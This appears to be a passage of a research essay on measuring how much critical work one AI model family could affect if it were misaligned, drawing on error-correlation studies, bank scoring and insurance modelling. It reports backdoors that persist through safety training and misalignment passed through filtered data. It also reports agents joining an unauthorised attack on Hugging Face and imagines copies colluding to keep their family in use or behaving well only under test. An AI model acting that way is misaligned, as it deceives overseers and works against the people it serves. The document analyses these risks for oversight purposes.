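Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face ranking. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher corrected agreement. Because every pair came from different developers, this agreement is not simply the result of one company reusing its own weights. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues did not establish its cause. If the trend has continued, switching from one leading model family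 to another protects a customer less from shared errors than it once did.

The overlap also makes models less reliable as checks on each other. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the official solutions. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

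All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, so shared family membership does not fully explain the previous result. The effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A bank that has GPT review Claude's work may therefore get a weaker check than it expects from using a different model family. The experiment used questions with known answers, so it does not show how well a judge would detect deliberate deception.

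### Shared errors in forecasts and programs

A similar overlap appears when models predict real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), then measured the correlation between the models' errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

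| Pair of models | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

The models may have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

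These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions each toss their own coin for every question and forecast 30% or 70%. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Without a baseline that removes this effect, 0.77 cannot show how much the models have in common. All three did overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so they tended to err in the same direction.

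Spiro tested one model from each family, so the study cannot show whether models from the same family behave more alike than models from different families. Its models, like those in Kim and colleagues' CV test, are also several generations behind the ones businesses were buying in late 2026.

Software engineers had already met the same problem with human programmers. If several teams separately write a program for the same task, a system can run all the versions and use the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed together far more often than expected if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.

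Ghanem also cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors. A company that asks one model to write code and another to review it therefore needs to know how often both miss the same flaw. Ghanem proposes measuring this as a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both models / (writer's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate)

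The reviewer's miss rate is measured on flaws planted without the writer's involvement. A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

Suppose a company has 1,000 programming tasks, of which 200 are hard. The model that writes the code makes a serious mistake in 40% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones, which gives 80 + 40 = 120 flaws. The model that reviews it misses half of the flaws in hard tasks and a tenth of those in easy ones, so 40 + 4 = 44 get past both. If the company tested each model separately, using flaws planted evenly across the tasks to test the reviewer, it would measure a reviewer miss rate of 18%. Assuming the models fail independently, it would then expect about 22 flaws to escape, half the actual number.

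But the two models in this example don't have to be related. They fail together only because the same tasks are hard for both, as they might be for two human programmers. The baseline determines whether that should count as evidence of a common flaw.

### How the baseline can change the verdict

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that one must first decide how much agreement to expect before saying models agree "too much". The corrections above account for each model's accuracy but treat all questions as equally difficult.

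A hypothetical test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones shows why this matters. Two unrelated models each have a 90% chance of getting any easy question right and a 10% chance of getting any hard one right, so both score 50% overall. Here, agreement means both are right or both are wrong.

The models agree on 82% of the easy questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on 82% of the hard ones, where the chances of a right and a wrong answer are swapped. If all the questions were equally difficult, the models would agree on half of them by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

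| Baseline | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Accuracy and difficulty | 82% | 82% | 0 |

From the same set of answers, an analyst using the first baseline would conclude that the models share many errors the baseline can't account for, while an analyst using the second would find no shared errors left to explain.

Jo and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face rankings using a standard method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Much of the excess agreement disappeared once they included difficulty, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

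This does not establish that the models fail independently, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose ten closely related models all fail the same five questions because of a gap in their training data. An analyst who tests only those ten will conclude that the questions are hard and miss the shared flaw. The analyst can detect it only by adding models that can answer those questions.

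The same thing happened with OpenAI's models. Their errors appeared unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but began to look correlated as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or so similar that the similarity did not show up in the data.

The result was clearer in the Hugging Face data, which cover a wider range of developers. The models fell into two clusters that overall accuracy and subject specialisation did not explain well. The clusters more closely matched the models' origins, including their contributors and families. Some similarity within families therefore seems to remain after correcting for difficulty, at least among openly available models.

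Better statistics cannot remove the need to choose a baseline. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of answers look independent, so an analyst has to decide in advance which causes of agreement to set aside. The right choice depends on the purpose. If two models both miss a dangerous drug interaction because it is hard to spot, the patient still suffers, so a hospital should care about the rate of shared errors without correcting for difficulty. Someone who wants to know whether a family's training has given its members something in common should correct for difficulty first.

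### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone with the right answers can spot a model's errors, but a hidden goal may produce none until the model has a chance to act on it, so researchers have to look for it in other ways. One approach is to give a model a known trait and see which other models acquire it.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In the experiments, a "teacher" model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generated sequences of numbers (for example, 412, 87, 903). The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student developed the same trait. Code and written reasoning from the teacher had the same effect, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in this way.

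The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the model each started from before its special training.

A simplified example shows why the base model matters. Suppose a single weight in one base model affects both the numbers the model produces and the animals it favours. Training the teacher to favour owls raises that weight from 1.0 to 1.3, which also slightly changes its numbers. A student from the same base starts at 1.0. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers raises the student's weight too, which also changes its answers about animals. In a model with a different base, the weights that affect numbers may not affect animal preferences, so the student can copy the numbers without acquiring the preference. Real models spread these influences over vast numbers of weights, but the principle is similar.

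Models can pass on traits through training data without anyone noticing the traits in the data, but this seems to happen only between models with the same base. This is the best experimental reason to expect k to be higher within a family than between families. Developers often train new models partly on text from their older ones, as Anthropic did by accident with an early version of Claude 4. If the older model had a hidden goal and the two models shared a base, filtering the text for suspicious content might not stop the new model from acquiring that goal.

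However, a shared brand name doesn't reliably show that models share a base. Developers seldom say whether they trained a new version from its predecessor's weights or from scratch. If they trained it from scratch, the finding gives little reason to expect hidden traits to pass through unrelated data. Within one commercial family, k could therefore be high between some versions and low between others.

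Traits may also survive when a developer continues training the same weights. Ghanem describes a preprint by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to insert exploitable bugs in code under a particular condition. The model still did so after further training intended to make it safe. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment shows that such a trait can persist, but not that one is likely to arise by itself.

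Copies can also share a trait, such as a preference for owls, without working together. For k to be high, the trait would have to be a goal that one copy could advance by helping another, such as keeping the family in use. The owl experiments show how such a goal could spread, but they do not show copies acting on it.

### Weaknesses shared through distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher directly, often on the same kinds of task, so it may pass on more than the subliminal effect does. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this kind of distillation gives students the same weaknesses. Its score is the smallest number of test inputs that together make a chosen share of a group of models fail, divided by the number of models.

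In a group of 20 models, a target of 85% means that 17 must fail. If a single input makes 17 fail, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If it takes ten different inputs, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. A low score means the models share weaknesses.

In a small controlled experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits and trained them all on 240,000 images labelled by one teacher. The score fell substantially, although each program failed about as often as before when tested individually. A company that tested them only individually would have missed that a single problem could now affect more of them at once.

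The same pattern appeared in language models. Groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude Opus had lower estimated scores than the groups they came from. The Claude group consisted of openly available models from five developers, which were then trained further on text attributed to Claude. The scores come from a search that may miss a smaller set of inputs, so part of the difference could be due to how well the search worked on each group.

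These results suggest that weaknesses can pass between model families even where hidden traits seem not to. Another developer's model might have different weights and still fail on the same inputs as Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's outputs. Counting such a model as an independent alternative would overstate how well it protects its users. Adding its work to Claude's effective reach would be just as wrong, since sharing a teacher's weaknesses does not make a student serve the teacher's ends. k between them would rise if a misaligned teacher could use those weaknesses to control its students, but the study did not test for this.

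### Whether identical investors coordinate

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, describes a simulation that came closer to testing joint action. AI programs played investors in a mutual fund, and each had to decide, without human help, whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. Investors who keep their shares do well if the fund survives, but a fund in middling condition will fail if enough others redeem.

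Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error which action earns more. The others were language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

| Condition of the fund | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All redeem, even when nothing justifies it | None redeem |
| Middling | All redeem | Some redeem and some stay |

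The Q-learning programs always received a small payment for redeeming, but sometimes received nothing for staying because the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the value a program assigned to staying, until all of them redeemed and ended up worse off.

The language models split for a different reason, which is that they disagreed about what the others would do. In the middle range, the best choice for each participant is whatever it expects the others to choose, so everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both reasonable outcomes. The instructions gave no reason to expect one over the other. Anand and colleagues found the disagreement in the written reasoning of identical models given identical instructions.

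This simulation is evidence against the idea that copies could coordinate without messages by predicting one another, because being identical was not enough when two answers were equally reasonable. Separate copies of a misaligned model would face a harder problem, since they would have to agree on a plan, a time and a role for each copy.

Partial cooperation might achieve very little. In the earlier port example, the scheduling, screening and payments copies all had to take part to obtain the container of chips. If each copy independently had a 60% chance of joining, all three would join only about 22% of the time (0.6³). Setting k at 0.6 would count 60% of the family's work as part of the plan, even though the plan would usually fail.

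The obstacle may also be easy to overcome. When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's condition, the models' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. This gave them a basis for choosing one outcome over the other. Copies in different companies might find a similar cue, such as a news report they could all read, although the simulation did not test this.

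The simulation is also limited as evidence about k, because its investors were each trying to earn money for themselves and shared no secret goal. The Q-learning programs all behaved identically but did not cooperate, since each acted only to protect itself. Uniform behaviour can therefore cause a crisis, such as a run on a fund, even when k is zero.

Copies that can communicate may behave very differently. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single unauthorised attack, the July break-in at Hugging Face. But all of those agents were in one company's test, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a copy of Claude working in a hospital would help one working in a bank.

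That distinction matters because agents controlled by one organisation can have the same instructions, objectives and ways of exchanging messages, while agents deployed by different organisations may have no common channel and conflicting objectives (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Reid and colleagues also warn that agents in a group can reinforce one another's mistakes, so agents may join a plan because others already have, even if no common goal led them there separately. Dividing 700 by 1,200 would therefore not give a value of k for a whole family spread across thousands of customers.

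### Why error correlation cannot stand in for k

Error correlation is not a reliable substitute for k, because models that make all the same mistakes can still work against each other. For example, two copies of a model could bargain over a lease, one for the landlord and one for the tenant, and both misread 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March. Their errors would match perfectly, but they would be opponents. Error correlation is tempting to use because researchers have measured it for hundreds of models, while almost nobody has measured joint action.

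Related models might also act together when their errors can't be compared. For example, one model might read X-rays while its sibling runs a payroll. They would never see the same inputs, so nobody could compare their errors at work. But if both had inherited a goal of keeping their model family in use, the payroll model might pay for something the hospital model needed.

Unlike k, the correlation between two families' errors is also the same in both directions and for any goal the models might have. Using this correlation as k could badly distort an estimate of reach. In the even world described earlier, six families do 10 units of work each. If an analyst took k between families to be 0.60, the rate at which HELM models gave the same wrong answer, each family's effective reach would be 10 + 0.60 × 50 = 40. If the analyst instead used a baseline that included difficulty and found almost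 no excess correlation, the estimate would fall to about 10, even though the models' behavior was the same.

Error correlation is some guide to how well model families could check each other, but not to whether they would join forces. Rivals that detect a misaligned family's misbehaviour make k negative, and a value of −0.2 was enough to cancel the family's reach in the even world. If overlapping blind spots cause rivals to miss half of the misbehaviour and k is only −0.1, the family keeps a reach of 5.

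To test k directly, researchers would place copies, siblings and rival models in separate simulated organisations, each working for a different user. They would give each model a chance to help another system against its own user's interests, and record how often it did so with and without a way to communicate. The share that helped would estimate k for that goal. The estimate would be too low if the models recognised the test and behaved well during it.

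## Combining the evidence into one estimate

No single sales figure, survey or official record shows a model family's whole footprint, so an analyst has to combine them. Bank supervisors already use similarly scattered data to score how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, and insurers use it to estimate how many of their clients one event could hit at once.

### How supervisors score banks

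The scoring method appears in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international standards for bank supervision. The method has 13 indicators in five categories, and each category makes up 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) outside the home country |
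| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms (6.67%), liabilities to them (6.67%), securities outstanding (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting of debt and shares (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives (6.67%), assets that are hard to value (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) |

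For each indicator, supervisors divide a bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. A bank that handles 3% of the sample's payments scores 300 for payments. The bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. A bank that scores above 130 must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The requirement rises with each additional 100 points.

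*BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reported that the November 2026 list of global systemic banks had 29 members, with JPMorgan Chase alone at the top. BNP Paribas' extra capital requirement rose from 1.5% to 2%. According to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), complexity affected that year's scores more than any other category did.

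Two parts of this method suit model families. The Basel Committee scores how much damage a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely the failure is. A footprint likewise describes what a model family could affect if it were misaligned, whether or not it is. The Committee also scores each banking group as a whole, so a bank cannot lower its score by dividing its business among subsidiaries. An analyst can similarly count all of a model family's versions and sales routes together.

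Other parts of the bank scoring method would mislead if applied to AI. Each bank's score is its share of a total, so no score would change if every bank doubled in size. Similarly, a model family that did 30% of all AI work would get the same score whether AI did 1% of a country's important work or half of it.

The Committee also limits the substitutability category to 500 points, because it found in 2013 that the category was raising scores more than intended for banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting. A bank with 12% of the sample's business in that category and 1% in each of the other four would score (1,200 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 320 without the limit. With the limit, it scores (500 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 180 and needs less extra capital. For a model family, the same limit would understate the importance of the services that are hardest to replace.

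### How insurers model one event that hits many clients

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for a single event, such as a storm, that causes losses for many policyholders. Reuters' *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* reports that Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, believes one technical outage can also bring claims from unconnected clients on several kinds of policy. Swiss Re notes that three companies controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) extends the concern to AI suppliers.

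Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer will usually pay between $4 million and $16 million a year. If all the clients rely on one model that fails for everyone at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

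*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. It identifies the failure of a widely used general-purpose model as the clearest new problem, because such a failure could cause linked losses at many insurers.

To model an accumulation, an insurer has to know which clients share a supplier. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2020) worked with the modelling firm RMS and several insurers on a standard format for recording such information. The insurer then imagines an event, estimates each dependent client's loss, adds up what its policies would pay, and estimates how often such an event might happen.

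The number of dependent clients is a poor guide to the loss, because the same outage can stop some clients for longer than others. CyberCube, which sells these models, separates the time a supplier is down from the time its client is down, and Munich Re's *Cloud Outages* stresses that one outage can affect companies very differently depending on how they built their systems. Suppose a cloud fails for 12 hours and 300 clients depend on it, each losing $10,000 for every hour it cannot work. Two hundred have a backup and recover in two hours, so together they lose $4 million. The other hundred need six hours to restart after the cloud returns, so they are down for 18 hours and lose $18 million. The total loss is $22 million, but an insurer that assumed every client was down for 12 hours would expect $36 million.

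In 2019, CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter applied 23 disaster scenarios to a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of US cyber insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *When Billion Dollar Cyber Losses Strike* (2019). One of the five costliest scenarios was a long outage at a leading cloud company, which O'Brien, Platt and colleagues put at $14.3 billion. Business interruption made up 92% of its insured cost. Like the FSB's criticality indicators, these models therefore mostly cover a service that stops, rather than one that works against its users.

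The results also depend heavily on guesswork. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurers' research body, warned that loss estimates for rare cyber events are very sensitive to their assumptions. Estimates can span a wide range even after an event. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Insurance Business) cites losses of $5–15 billion from an outage at one technology company in November 2025. Losses from AI may be even harder to estimate. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports the reinsurance broker's view that existing methods struggle with flaws that can spread quickly across industries and countries.

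Insurers do not yet have the client records that such a model would need. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced and falls under ordinary policies, and it urges insurers to start tracking this exposure. It also states that over 80% of deployments depend on three developers, but the largest developer's share could still be anything from about 27% upwards.

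### Similar failures in separate systems

*The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 study that Zurich Insurance Group commissioned from the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration from correlation, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*. Concentration means that organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so one disruption hits them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, designs or ways of reaching decisions. Correlated failures may have no obvious starting point, and insurers might notice the link only after similar complaints, lawsuits and claims appear at unrelated companies.

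The study drew on 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside experts. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports its conclusion that using several AI suppliers gives companies a false sense of security. The interviews are good evidence of what insurers worry about, but they cannot establish how often different systems fail together, and most of the people interviewed worked for Zurich, the study's sponsor. The experiments on shared errors are more direct evidence, although how much correlation they find depends on the baseline.

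A footprint should count only concentration, because a shared error does not mean that one model family is doing another's work. But concentration and correlation can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) considers an insurer that changes vendors when both vendors use the same underlying model. The insurer's exposure may stay the same, and the apparent correlation between the two products is concentration in one model. The paper also notes that insurers with a common model may still make different decisions, because their clients and calculations differ. Researchers could measure the effect of sharing by replacing the common model with separately trained ones while keeping the insurers' data, storm scenarios and procedures the same.

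Insurance claims records may eventually help estimate substitutability. According to IT-Online, a November 2026 report by the insurer Allianz Commercial sorts AI losses into four kinds. In the first three, AI causes the harm directly, contributes to a wider business or legal problem, or helps a criminal. In the fourth, AI-dependency loss, something else starts the problem, but reliance on AI makes it last longer or cost more. If a flood cuts off a warehouse's planning system for a day and nobody there remembers how to plan deliveries by hand, the extra days of delay are a measure of how hard the system is to replace.

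Few such records exist so far. Allianz is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros, but AI would not be among commercial insurers' top 20 causes of loss. This is partly because insurers may record AI losses under headings such as cyber or product liability, and a claim filed that way is unlikely to identify the model family.

The Zurich study's advice to companies is also useful for measuring a model family's reach. According to Kommersant's *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, the study suggests that companies find out which models their vendors use, settle which decisions a system may make alone, and check whether they could replace the system or switch it off without halting important work. The answers would show where companies depend on a model without knowing it, how much authority they give it, and how easily they could replace it.

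### A procedure for estimating a footprint

An analyst could combine these quantities in seven steps:

1. Choose the unit. For a goal that training might have given every version, count the whole family, including its developer's own use. For a flaw in one version, count only that version.
2. List the important functions in each sector and weight them. In finance, these might be payments, lending, fraud checks and trading.
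3. Estimate the family's direct share of the AI work in each function.
4. Add the work it does inside other companies' products and through cloud resellers, without counting any work twice.
5. Multiply by the family's authority in each function.
6. Adjust for substitutability, using the time that users would need to replace the family.
7. Carry a low and a high value through every step.

Without the adjustment for substitutability, the calculation is:

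footprint = sum over functions of (weight × (direct share + hidden share − overlap) × authority)

The overlap between companies that buy Claude directly and those that get it through a vendor can be large. Suppose 100 lenders of equal size use AI to check loan applications. Thirty buy Claude directly and 25 have it inside a vendor's software. If ten do both, Claude reaches 45 lenders. If the overlap is unknown, the total could be anywhere from 30 to 55. Revenue can also be counted twice, for example by adding Amazon's sales of Claude to Anthropic's revenue.

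An analyst has to multiply share by authority for each function before averaging across functions. Suppose a model family writes 60% of a bank's AI-drafted letters, all of which a person approves, and does 10% of its AI payment checks, 20% of which take effect without approval. If the functions have equal weight, the footprint is (60% × 0 + 10% × 20%) / 2 = 1%. Averaging the shares and the authority separately would give 35% × 10% = 3.5%, which is too high because the family does most of its work where it has no authority.

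Substitutability works better as a separate figure than as part of the estimate, because it affects how long a footprint lasts rather than its size. Predictions of how long it would take to replace Claude at the Pentagon ranged from minutes to 18 months, a spread wide enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. An analyst could report, for example, a footprint of 2% that users could remove in 30 days.

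### An example with four sectors

The table describes a hypothetical model family, and all its numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for GPT, Claude, Gemini or any other real family. Each share includes hidden dependence, and the four sectors have equal weight.

| Sector | Assumed share of AI work | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 15–44% | Possible shares of the largest model supplier in the 2024 British survey |
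| Software | 20–54% | Roughly the coding shares that Menlo gave OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Government | 5–40% | A guess, since official records seldom name the model |
| Infrastructure | 1–20% | A guess, since few operators name their AI suppliers |
| Average | 10.25–39.5% | |

If 1–10% of the family's work takes effect without approval in every sector, its footprint is between about 0.1% (10.25% × 1%) and 4% (39.5% × 10%). The 1–10% range is another assumption, loosely based on evidence from British finance. This estimate does not account for substitutability.

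By this estimate, the family does about 0.1–4% of important AI work in the four sectors without anyone's approval. Its share of all important work depends on how much of that work AI does. If AI did a fifth of it, the range would fall to 0.02–0.8%.

Authority contributes more to the uncertainty than market share does, although most of the published evidence concerns market share. The high value for authority is ten times the low one, while the high average share is just under four times the low one. Fixing the family's share of the work at 25% would still leave a footprint of anywhere from 0.25% to 2.5%, whereas fixing authority at 3% would narrow the range to between 0.3% and 1.2%.

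Infrastructure is the only sector where the share is the less certain of the two quantities, with a twentyfold range. That range has little effect on the average because even the high value is small. Equal weights also give infrastructure no more influence than the other sectors, which is hard to defend if the model family might be running a power grid.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who found that in one database of AI incidents the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This does not prove that oversight halves the harm, because the two groups may contain different kinds of system, and a driverless car can injure someone far more easily than a program that drafts letters.

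The calculation also assumes that human approval removes all of a model's influence, but some approvers will accept recommendations without checking them. If approved work counted for a tenth as much as unapproved work, the footprint would be 1.1–7.5%. The low end would rise more than tenfold, and market share would become a larger source of uncertainty than authority. The tenth is a guess, so an analyst would also need to know how often people catch a bad recommendation.

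### How the weights change the ranking

Two more hypothetical families show how much depends on the sector weights. Both have the same authority everywhere, so only their shares matter.

| | Finance | Software | Government | Infrastructure | Average, equal weights | Average, public sectors weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| Family B | 15% | 20% | 35% | 18% | 22% | 23% |

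A leads when each sector counts for a quarter. B leads in the last column, where finance and software count for 15% each, government 30% and infrastructure 40%. If the other three sectors are weighted equally, B overtakes A once infrastructure's weight exceeds about 38%. The right weight depends on which harms people most want to prevent, so no data can determine it. The Basel Committee made the same kind of judgement when it weighted its categories equally.

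A single function can reverse the ranking again. Suppose infrastructure has 50 functions of equal weight, and A does all the AI work in one of them while B does all of it in nine. If A's function is balancing the supply and demand of electricity, a failure there could stop the other 49. Counting A's infrastructure share as 100% instead of 2% would raise its average in the last column from 17.3% to 56.5%, above B's 23%.

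That would exaggerate A's position if engineers checked everything it did or could easily run the grid without it. A separate list of critical functions can record whether either condition holds, which model family performs each function, what authority it has and how long it would take to replace.

### Disclosures that would narrow the ranges

Outsiders can recalculate a bank's score because banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators, and the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals alongside its list. Model developers have no comparable duty. The table lists the disclosures that would help most, with invented answers to show how each would change the example's original footprint of 0.1–4%.

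| Disclosure | Who could provide it | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| How much of each model's work takes effect without approval | Organisations that use the models | If the answer is 2–4%, the footprint is 0.2–1.6% |
| The developer and version of every model in government systems | Government agencies | If the family's share is 20%, the footprint is 0.14–3.5% |
| Each family's share of AI work in finance | Financial supervisors | If the share is 30%, the footprint is 0.14–3.6% |
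| The models inside software products | Software vendors and cloud resellers | Narrows hidden dependence in every sector |
| Functions whose loss would stop a sector, and replacement times | Infrastructure operators, in confidence | Leaves the sum unchanged but fills in the separate list |

Data on the model's authority to act would narrow the range far more than an exact market share in any one sector. Organisations could collect much of it by logging which actions a model takes on its own and which a person approves. They could also measure how well approval works by planting a few known errors among the model's recommendations and counting how many the staff catch.

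Estimating a model family's share requires a total as well as the family's own figure. If a developer announced that its models had settled three million insurance claims, nobody could calculate their share without knowing how many claims AI had settled altogether. A regulator that collected the same figure from every developer could publish the total without revealing any company's figure.

Insurers could gather some of this information sooner than regulators, because they can ask for it whenever a client renews a policy. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers also work with model developers to track clients' use of AI. These methods would miss organisations that do not buy such insurance and most activity inside the developers, which can use a model family to help build its successors.
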